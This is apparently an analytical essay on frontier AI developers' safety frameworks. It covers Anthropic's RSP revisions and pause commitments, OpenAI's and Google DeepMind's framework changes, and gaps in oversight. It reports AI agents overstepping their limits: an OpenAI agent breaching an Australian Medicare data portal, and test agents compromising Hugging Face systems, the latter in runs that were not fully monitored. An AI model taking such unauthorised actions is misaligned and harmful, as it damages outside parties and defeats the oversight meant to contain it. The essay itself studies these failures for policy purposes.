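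A mix of both kinds of work is easier to justify than either alone, because the first effort spent on each does the most good. Anthropic's public safety goals include both. In early 2026 it set a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal system that finds ways past its weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished the system in October 2026. The company has also started exploratory security projects that may take much longer to produce results.

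### The Medicare breach

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do and don't cover which systems it will be able to reach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age, the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

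In this case the agent was the intruder, and the victim was a government that had no part in developing it. A threat model in which a criminal asks an AI for help would not cover this. In July, agents being tested on their cyberattack skills compromised the systems of another outside organisation, the AI company Hugging Face. Both incidents happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical.

OpenAI believes, from later tests, that the safeguards it already used on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident had they been in place. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. It has since widened that coverage and tightened its rules for research. British air defences were similarly uneven in 1940, when Germany gained bases opposite a thinly defended coast.

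The three-month delay in Australia also matters because the government could not learn from the attack during that time. Barth and colleagues showed that a defender can do well by learning from attacks, provided it can observe them. At the current rate estimated by METR, the length of task AI can complete grows about 1.8-fold in three months.

### Adaptation or weaker commitments

Developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind has issued four since May 2024. Plans have to change when the threat changes quickly, but a company under commercial pressure can also use revisions to drop rules that have become inconvenient.

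Some changes have made the frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind added lower thresholds in April 2026 to catch significant risks earlier. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement, but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. In 2025 OpenAI gave much more attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes this, but finds that the new text "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

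Other changes have removed dangers from the list. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed the part of the standard meant to prevent theft of the model, so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's safeguards, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that danger. The reasoning is plausible, but changing a standard so soon before having to meet it invites suspicion.

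The most disputed revision came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. The new policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

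Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company follows it, nobody pauses. Bier and colleagues found the same kind of gap between what suits separate owners and what a central defender would choose. Anthropic accepts that the best solution is probably for third parties to hold all leading developers to the same standard.

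The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. He still thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make future agreements between developers and governments harder. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

The revision also changed how uncertainty affects Anthropic's obligations. In May 2025, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards because it was unsure of a model's abilities. The 2026 policy commits the company to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk better than Anthropic is. If the evidence about competitors is unclear, neither commitment applies, though Anthropic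 says it would still strongly consider a pause.

Developers sometimes slow down without a firm rule requiring it. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. By November it had also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But the summer pause followed a public incident, and the company itself decided when to resume.

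Anthropic has announced that it has met its AI research threshold, in the first major test of the new policy. Meeting the threshold calls for the company to monitor its own AI development more closely and pursue more ambitious security research. Outside experts must also review any heavily redacted risk report on a model that crosses the threshold. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications".
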